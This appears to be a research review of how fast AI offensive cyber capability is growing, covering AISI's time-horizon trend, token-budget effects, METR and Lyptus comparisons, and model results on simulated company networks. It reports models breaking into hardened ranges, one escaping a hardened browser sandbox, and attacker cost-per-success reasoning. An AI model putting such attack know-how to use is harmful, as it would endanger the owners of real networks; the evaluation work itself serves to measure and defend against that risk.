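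The six longest tasks are probably a smaller problem for this figure than for the newest models' estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes, so its estimate depends mostly on much shorter tasks, which are more plentiful. AISI applied the check only to models from before Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether the later jump was real.

### One jump or a faster trend

The two explanations that AISI left open in May, a one-off jump and a faster trend, are hard to tell apart at first. Starting from four hours, the best model's 80% horizon would reach 6.2 hours after three months if it doubled every 4.7 months, and eight hours if it doubled every three months. AISI's error bands are much wider than that difference. After a year, the horizons would be about 23 and 64 hours, which should be distinguishable, but only with tasks far longer than any in the narrow suite.

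Two companies made the jump within weeks of each other, which is some evidence for a faster trend. In the scores that gentic news reported for expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 was 19 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4, and Mythos Preview was 20 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. It seems more likely that Anthropic and OpenAI both benefited from a general cause, such as larger training runs or better training methods, than that each got lucky separately in the same spring. A general cause could continue to produce gains.

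The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better on the simulated networks than the earlier one, and AISI concluded that new versions of the same model can noticeably change its assessment of the frontier. This makes a trend based on release dates slightly arbitrary. A difference of a few weeks matters little to a line fitted over 15 months, but it matters more over a single spring.

The two models may not mark a break in the trend. They were released close together, so they show progress at only one point in time, and AI progress has always been uneven. AISI called their gains some of the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023, which implies that there had been comparable jumps before. A curve of steady doubling smooths over such jumps, and with only a handful of models AISI can't say how far above the curve a model has to be to count as a break. METR's software results also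 showed a smaller change. AISI found that adding Mythos Preview to them shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

The jump had also not spread to every developer by the summer. AISI tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that the best of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the narrow tasks. That put it about four months behind those two models, which were at the frontier in February. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Repeating them after a similar delay would suggest that the gains came from methods that spread easily, while a long delay would suggest that they depended on something only the largest companies had.

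By December AISI had more evidence. It described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The Jakarta Post quotes the institute as seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. It also reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute, which the government had founded to prevent such surprises.

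This makes it much less likely that April was an isolated jump followed by a lull. The evidence for a shorter doubling time is weaker, because AISI measured its trend in expert time and a success on one network can't be converted to that scale. A second large jump on top of the old pace would also look much the same. Still, the large gains in April and again by December exceed what a 4.7-month doubling time predicts, so a faster trend now seems more likely.

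AISI cannot yet say how much faster AI cyber capability is growing than it had estimated. To measure this, it would need to add many tasks that take people well over 12 hours to its narrow suite, and time people on them. A single successful attempt at a 40-hour task takes a specialist a full working week, and specialists often fail.

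## What happens when models may use more computing

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months applies to models limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, recent models' 80% horizons grew six- or sevenfold, and the trend line through them became steeper. The pace of progress AISI reports therefore depends partly on how much computing it allows.

### What the cap is for

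The fixed cap on computing keeps results comparable between models and makes the newest ones fail often enough for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that its horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

In experiments with larger budgets, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent usually rereads the record of its work before each new command, so once that record reaches 100,000 tokens, 25 more commands use up 2.5 million. If AISI counts tokens the same way for its trend, the cap leaves a model little room for trial and error on a task that takes an expert all day.

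A larger token budget made little difference to how well older models performed. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that most models' success rates levelled off at token counts far below METR's limits. Those models tended to lose track of their work and recover badly from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost of running them.

### The first tests with larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this had changed with the models released in November 2025. ("Inference" means running a finished model, not training it.) AISI worked with Irregular, an AI security company, and each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so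 both organisations used software that condensed the record of earlier work.

The newer models improved when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Older models also improved, but by less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, four times the cap AISI uses for its trend, would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

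AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over five points. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

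AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, the software around them. But the older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, and the newer ones gained more, so at least part of the improvement must come from the models. The models also made too few attempts for AISI to estimate their success rates precisely.

Keeping the horizons comparable and measurable is a better reason for the low cap than saving money. With the 50-million limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in the narrow suite would cost about $5,000 per model, which is a small amount for an institute with £66 million a year.

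### Twelve models on seven tests

McFadyen and colleagues then examined whether the effect was limited to hacking. They covered 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though no single test included all of them. They ran six models on five tests in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For hacking, they reused AISI's earlier results. These covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models on the simulated network "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million.

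On the five tests outside hacking, the benefit of going beyond the usual published budget varied greatly:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
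| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small because evaluators already allow large budgets on those two tests, so most of the benefit comes before the usual stopping point. AISI's July 2026 study, *More compute, more capability*, draws on the same experiments and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

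Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work. A model trying to break into a program can see an attack fail and try another, but a model giving medical advice has no comparable way to test its advice. McFadyen and colleagues also told the models in the hacking tests whether they had succeeded. That feedback would make some tests unrealistically easy, but it is reasonable for hacking because an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

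All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, though a model counted as still improving if it gained as little as one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The evidence that newer models use tokens better is stronger. The rank correlation between a model's release date and how steeply its success rate rose with its token budget was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model improved more steeply than every older one.

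To see where the improvement came from, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. For the capture-the-flag tasks, their regression implies that a task of average difficulty was about 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model, from April 2026, than of the oldest, from April 2025. The gains were largest on harder tasks. The models also became more reliable on tasks they could already do.

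Progress was less even on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. Some of these declines could be due to chance. If two models each have a 60% chance of solving a task and make five attempts each, the newer one will score lower about 37% of the time. But a new model could also really be worse at a particular kind of problem, so a rising average does not guarantee that it can do everything the old one could.

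These experiments used one simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. Another study, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving as the budget grew, but the gain from each doubling of the budget eventually shrank, and beyond a certain point continuing an attempt improved results no faster than starting a new one. AISI's steady gain per doubling may therefore not continue far beyond the budgets it tested.

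### Why the longest tasks fail first

Long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a fixed cap affects them most. To measure this, AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each task and compared that number with the task's human time. It did this for 78 of its own hacking tasks, using 11 models, and for 211 of METR's software tasks, using 20 models. The relationship was roughly a power law:

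tokens needed = c · t^p

Here t is the human time, c is a constant and p is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If p is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If p is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI used the successful attempt with the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted tokens are unlikely to explain the pattern, and longer tasks probably need more tokens because they involve more work.

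Suppose that a one-hour task needs a million tokens and that p is 1. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is then enough for tasks of up to two and a half hours, and a model will fail every longer task however capable it is. With 50 million tokens, the limit rises to 50 hours. In AISI's tests, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours. MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, has models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

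AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are hard to reconcile with its power law. Even if p is 1, an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task under the power law, compared with about 1,000 times as many in the round figures. The fitted exponent is the better guide because it comes directly from the data.

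Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, so most of what they gained from a larger budget in the narrow suite must have come on shorter tasks.

Giving a model more attempts often fails to make up for a low token cap. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. On any one task, a model's successful attempts tend to use similar numbers of tokens. If a task usually takes about 20 million, eight attempts capped at 2.5 million each will nearly all run out of tokens before finishing, though together they use as many tokens as one attempt that would probably succeed. This also helps to explain the smooth overall curve, because different tasks become solvable at different budgets and each increase adds a few more.

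McFadyen and colleagues found something similar outside hacking. On the three tests where models worked with tools, splitting the largest budget into ten short attempts solved only about 3 to 6 percentage points more of the tasks than using it on one long attempt. On the two question-and-answer tests, the gains were 19 and 28 points.

### How the horizon and the doubling time change

AISI's July study recalculated the 80% horizons at different token budgets. It reused the same attempts, counting one as a success at 2.5 million tokens only if the model had finished by then. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours at 50 million. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect with its own tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every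 six months, safety researchers find*, a horizon of 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens rose to 10.5 hours at 10 million.

AISI raised the token budget 20-fold, but the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. If models had failed only because they ran out of tokens, the horizons should have grown at least 20-fold under the power law. So the cap explains only part of the models' failures on longer tasks. Many of the remaining failures are presumably on tasks that the models cannot yet do with any budget AISI tried.

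The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the narrow suite, so the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. When a model passes nearly every task, the result also depends heavily on the penalty in AISI's fit. A safer conclusion is that the horizon at 50 million tokens is several times longer than at 2.5 million.

For models released in the year before the July study, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A slope 1.6 times as steep divides the doubling time by 1.6. Applied to AISI's main estimate, this gives

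4.7 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months

The horizon would then grow about 17-fold a year instead of 5.9-fold. This is only an illustration, because the two fits cover different periods. The 4.7-month estimate covers late 2024 to February 2026, while the 60% figure comes from a later year that includes the large gains of spring 2026.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times for that later year of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million, apparently read from AISI's chart. The first range is plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, and the frontier reached roughly two hours by spring or summer 2026. That is about 2.9 doublings, or one every two and a half to three months. However, neither range is a good basis for predicting the next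 year, because a line fitted to a single year that ends with an unusually large jump will be steep whether or not the jump marks a lasting change.

The finding that the trend is steeper at larger token budgets is more robust than any of these doubling times. The trend steepens because newer models gain more from extra tokens, which AISI and Irregular had already seen in their separate sets of tasks. The result could have been different, because newer models also need fewer tokens per solution, which should help them under a tight cap. The regression by McFadyen and colleagues implies that the newest model, on the capture-the-flag tasks within its reach, wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solution as the oldest. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, it wrote about 40% as many.

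The token budget matters less when AISI compares two models of similar ability. In its July study of open-weight models, AISI matched each one to the closed model it resembled, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The matches did not change when AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and the full suite.

AISI now tests frontier models at several computing budgets and is trying to find the smallest informative budget for each test. It has also released a tool, listed among its posts as optstop, that concentrates computing on the results that are still uncertain. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 attempts, each cut off at a million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation allowed 50 million tokens for each of five attempts at 107 tasks, or nearly 27 billion tokens in all, over a thousand times as many as the 20 short attempts. But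 they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Small tests can show that a model is better than the last one without showing what defenders most need to know, which is what it can newly do.

### Which budget a real attacker would have

A cap of 2.5 million tokens is far too low to represent a determined attacker. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 and 50 million about $43. If a skilled human hacker charged $100 an hour, a 12-hour task would cost $1,200, and an attacker willing to pay that much would be unlikely to stop a model after spending $2.

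A fixed cap gets stricter as tasks get longer. At the same prices, two dollars is about 8% of the human cost of a 15-minute task, but less than 0.2% of the human cost of a 12-hour one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models' running costs rise. Models may take on work that would also have cost more to give to a person, or they may use more computing relative to the human cost of the same work. Only the second makes a model more expensive relative to a person. AISI could keep the cap from getting stricter on long tasks by setting each task's budget at a fixed share of what an expert would cost. That would still treat all models alike, while giving them a fair chance at long tasks. Comparing models with people on spending requires a common unit, such as dollars (METR, 2026).

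The best budget for an attacker also depends on how many targets would be acceptable. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At Opus prices, the short attempts cost about $34 per success and the long ones up to about $140. A criminal who can choose among thousands of similar companies would do better with short attempts, moving on when one fails. An intelligence service that wants one particular network cannot move on so easily, so a budget of 50 million tokens or more is the better guide for that attacker. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks fell at first as the budget grew and then rose, because very large budgets prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

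Cheaper models let more people afford large token budgets. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost 28 cents. These were among the easier tasks for the models, and AISI used advertised prices, so an attacker's costs could differ. Still, token costs this low are unlikely to deter many attackers. Help Net Security reported that even on AISI's hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

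Real attackers are limited by the risk of detection as well as by money. An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own computer can let a model keep failing until the budget runs out, and the 50-million-token results probably apply fairly well to that situation. But inside a company's network, every failed command gives someone another chance to notice the intrusion, so the attacker may have to stop long before the tokens run out.

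## What other groups have measured

Other groups have also found that the length of tasks AI models can complete is growing exponentially, and that it has grown faster since 2024. Their estimates of the doubling time since then range from about three to six months, so AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is near the middle. Most of these groups use METR's method and several reuse its data, so their results support AISI's estimate less strongly than independent studies would.

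### METR's software tasks

METR's results on software tasks imply a slightly faster trend than AISI's results on hacking. AISI calculated the software trend from METR's 80% horizons for frontier models, starting with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. Excluding Claude Mythos Preview, these horizons doubled every 4.2 months.

METR's own doubling times use the 50% horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated them:

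| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 131 days is about 4.3 months, and METR's interval around it runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months, which includes AISI's 4.7. (METR had not retested the earliest models, so both figures in the top row use the same old results for them.)

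A later starting point gives a shorter doubling time, so METR's data also show progress speeding up. The short doubling time in the bottom row is largely due to the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and METR gives 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled three times in the first seven months and three more times in the next eleven. AISI's calculation from METR's data starts partway through the first jump, which helps to explain why its doubling time is 4.2 months when METR's figure since 2024 is under three months.

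When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks this happened because the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. If a comparable change to AISI's tasks moved its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months by a fifth in either direction, the new estimate would be about 3.8 or 5.6 months. That range is wider than the 4.1 to 5.0 months AISI got by leaving out one model at a time.

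METR published its January figures before it corrected the penalty in its curve fitting. METR found that this affected recent models more than older ones. Even the largest cut to a model's time horizon, 20%, would lengthen the doubling time by only about 5% if it came at the end of a period with more than six doublings. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) refitted METR's published horizons in October and got a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131.

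### The limits of METR's measurements

METR's tasks also became too easy for the newest models. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Those tasks could not measure Mythos Preview's range well. The page gave no time horizon for GPT-5.5, the other model that had exceeded AISI's trend.

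The uncertainty was already large in February. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But as Lee points out, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, about five times as many as AISI, but it had human timings for only five of them.

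METR has since added harder tasks. It published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

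Hacking is probably mostly among the fast-growing capabilities because a computer can score it, but the judgement needed for a long attack may be improving more slowly.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while treating the times people took to complete the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

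METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, the long tasks take a typical expert longer than METR's times suggest, and the true doubling time is shorter. AISI's timings could have the same problem.

### Lyptus's hacking tasks

The most useful comparison for AISI's finding is Lyptus Research's study of AI hacking, published in April 2026. It used METR's method but its own set of 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts took part. The Decoder reports that the 50% horizon in the study doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

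The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026). That is about 8.5 doublings in seven years. At one doubling every 5.7 months, just over four of them came after the start of 2024. The other four took about five years, or more than a year each. So Lyptus also found a large acceleration, using tasks that AISI did not choose.

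Lyptus's recent trend is slower than AISI's, at about 4.3-fold growth a year compared with 5.9-fold, but the difference may arise because Lyptus's estimate starts at the beginning of 2024 and AISI's starts late that year. AISI's November 2025 figure implied a doubling time of roughly ten months before reasoning models arrived. Ten months at that pace followed by 15 months at AISI's faster pace gives an average doubling time of about six months, close to Lyptus's 5.7.

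Lyptus gave its models 2 million tokens per task, slightly fewer than AISI does. With 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon increased by the equivalent of about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured. The Lyptus researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating the pace. That would be true if newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, as AISI found in its own tests.

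The same model can have very different horizons in different studies. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about three hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks but about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The studies' doubling times differ much less, as one would expect if a test's difficulty and token budget shift every model's horizon by a similar proportion.

### Task times inferred from models' results

BRIDGE, the method that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026 for inferring task times from models' results, uses the formula

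P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − d)))

Here P is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. When θ equals d, the chance is 50%. The number k describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates θ, d and k from a large table of successes and failures.

On 170 of METR's tasks, the time a person needed grew by a factor of about 2.26 with each extra point of difficulty. This let Liu and colleagues estimate how long a person would need for tasks that nobody had timed, including repairs to real software, machine-learning competitions, office work and Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges.

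BRIDGE calculates its six-month doubling time by taking the best model in each two-month period and converting that model's ability into a task length. On BRIDGE's ability scale, the best models gained about 0.85 points every six months.

BRIDGE shows that the pattern of successes and failures across many tests fits steady exponential growth, so the trend is less likely to come from a few tasks with inaccurate human completion times. But if METR's human times for long tasks are too long relative to those for short ones, each added point of difficulty multiplies the human time by less than 2.26, and the doubling time is longer than six months.

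BRIDGE also provides little evidence about the hardest hacking tasks. It excluded every Cybench task that no model had solved, because a task's difficulty can't be estimated reliably from failures alone.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Tasks | Success rate | Token budget | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | 80% | 2.5 million | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
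| AISI, from METR's data | Mostly software | 80% | Checked for each model | Since September 2024 | 4.2 months |
| METR | Mostly software | 50% | Checked for each model | 2019 to 2025 | 6.5 months |
| METR | Mostly software | 50% | Checked for each model | 2023 to 2025 | 4.3 months |
| METR | Mostly software | 50% | Checked for each model | 2024 to 2025 | 2.9 months |
| Malo and colleagues | METR's | 50% | METR's | Since 2023 | 4.2 months |
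| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2 million | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2 million | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Liu and colleagues | Software, office work and hacking | 50% | Mostly capped at 1,000 turns | Up to early 2026 | About 6 months |

The period covered affects a group's results more than any other difference in the table. METR's doubling time falls from 6.5 months to 2.9 as the starting point moves from 2019 to 2024, and Lyptus's falls from 9.8 to 5.7.

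METR's estimate of the doubling time changed by a fifth when it introduced new tasks. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months and Lyptus's of 5.7 months also differ by about a fifth, so a difference in tasks could explain the whole gap between them.

METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, whereas AISI's low token cap makes hacking capability appear to grow more slowly. With budgets more like METR's, AISI might find that hacking capability is growing faster than software capability, the opposite of what the table shows.

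The choice of success rate probably explains little of the difference between the groups' estimates. AISI's November 2025 estimate was the same at success rates of 50% and 80%, and METR describes its own trends at those two rates as very similar.

### How much the agreement is worth

The nine rows use only three separate sets of human times. Six rows use METR's, including AISI's second row, the refit by Malo and colleagues, and BRIDGE. Any agreement among those six mostly shows that METR's data give similar results under different calculations.

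AISI and Lyptus also use METR's method for turning results into a trend. If the figures for how long tasks take people are misleading in the same way for all three groups, as they would be if Witkin is right about long tasks, all three trends will be wrong in the same direction.

The groups also test largely the same models, which come from a few companies. Those companies train their models on automatically scored tasks, so three groups could measure the same rapid improvement on such tasks even if the models were improving more slowly at other work.

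Shared software is a smaller concern. METR now runs its tests on Inspect, a program that AISI developed. When METR ran five models on both Inspect and its own older program, the horizons differed by 5% to 35%, well within their error bands.

Lyptus remains the best support for AISI's finding because it used different hacking tasks and its own experts. Its results make it unlikely that the acceleration appears only in AISI's private test suite. The study can't confirm the jump in spring 2026 because its newest models date from February.

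### Tests that report scores

Later evidence comes from tests that report how many tasks a model solves, without converting them into human time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of hacking tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
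| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber is the most realistic of these. It gives the model a goal and real, current software or hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier model, and found previously unknown flaws in products including a widely used database system and a common browser. CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks with many stages, and Astra succeeded at least once in nine of its ten scenarios.

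A rough conversion suggests that these gains are faster than AISI's trend of doubling every 4.7 months. The overall success rate on FrontierCyber rose from 15% to 38%, an increase of about 1.2 in the log odds of success. In METR's 2025 results, each doubling of task length lowered the log odds by about 0.5 to 0.7, so Astra's gain is equivalent to about two doublings of task length. CyScenarioBench gives a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably came out after GPT-5.5, which dates from spring 2026, and OpenAI had assessed Astra by 1 September. Sol and Astra were therefore probably less than five months apart, which is long enough for only about one doubling at AISI's rate.

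This conversion is much weaker evidence than a fitted trend, because it takes its scale from older models on software tasks and compares only two models from one company. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also imperfect, since both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Progress was uneven, with Astra no better than its predecessor at evasion, which matters a great deal to an intruder who has to stay unnoticed.

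ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, so the test can no longer measure further improvement. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen material about the flaws during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory of old flaws therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

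Irregular and OpenAI reached different conclusions about well-protected targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its browser test ran with the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack, switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and took control of the computer. OpenAI's experts led that assessment, and their choice of targets and methods may have helped Astra succeed. The two results are compatible if Astra can sometimes defeat strong protection, but not reliably.

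### Evidence from inside AI companies

METR has also looked for acceleration in AI capability generally. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, it concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and the uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times.

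METR's finding bears on whether the jump in spring 2026 was a single event. As thezvi concedes, one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise grew at an unchanged pace. But the data also include more recent models that Anthropic uses internally, and a single jump no longer fits once those are added. AISI's published trend can leave out such internal models.

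Outsiders can't verify much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The finding also concerns scores on well-specified tests, so it has the same main weakness as the time horizons.

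OpenAI's records of its own research work are less tidy and show slower progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed research tasks unaided:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could manage at that fairly low success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. A logistic curve drawn through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months.

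On the same curves, however, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents gained less on shorter tasks than on longer ones. These figures are only illustrative, since no point on either curve is above 46%. But Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

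Part of that gap may arise because researchers tend to give harder work to an agent that has proved itself, which would keep its success rate down while its ability rises. But breaking into a defended company is also messy work, so the length of the real attacks a model can reliably complete may be growing more slowly than AISI's 80% horizon on self-contained tasks.

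## Attacks on simulated company networks

Models improved very quickly in 2026 on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used to test long attacks. Before April, no publicly released model had completed even a weakly defended range. By November, two OpenAI models were completing a much better protected one in every run that finished. These results support the view that capability is doubling faster than AISI's estimate of every 4.7 months, but they can't be used to calculate a new doubling time.

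### The first two ranges

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any login details, and McFadyen and colleagues describe its goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI groups the 32 steps of the attack into nine milestones to measure how far a model got even when the attack failed. "Cooling Tower", the range with an industrial control system, has only seven steps, but it has been harder for models.

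AISI has raised its estimate of how long an expert would need to complete The Last Ones. The estimate was 14 hours in its first study of the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and 20 hours in its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is about half a doubling, or nearly two and a half months of AI progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

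The steps also vary in length. The study estimates that an expert would need about 6 of the 14 hours for the first 22 steps, an average of 16 minutes each, and the other 8 hours for the last ten, an average of 48 minutes each. A model that completes the first two-thirds of the steps has therefore done work that would take less than half of the expert's time.

### Seven models over eighteen months

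The same study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Each generation of models did better than the one before it with the same number of tokens.

Larger token budgets also increased the number of steps completed, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same number. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budget.

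Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, roughly six more than with 10 million. With the number of tokens held fixed, newer models had taken about 14 months to add six steps. An attacker could get the same gain immediately, without extra skill, by paying for a longer run, which cost AISI about $85 in total.

Even so, none of the seven models came close to finishing. The best attempt at The Last Ones completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt completed more than three.

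### The results of spring 2026

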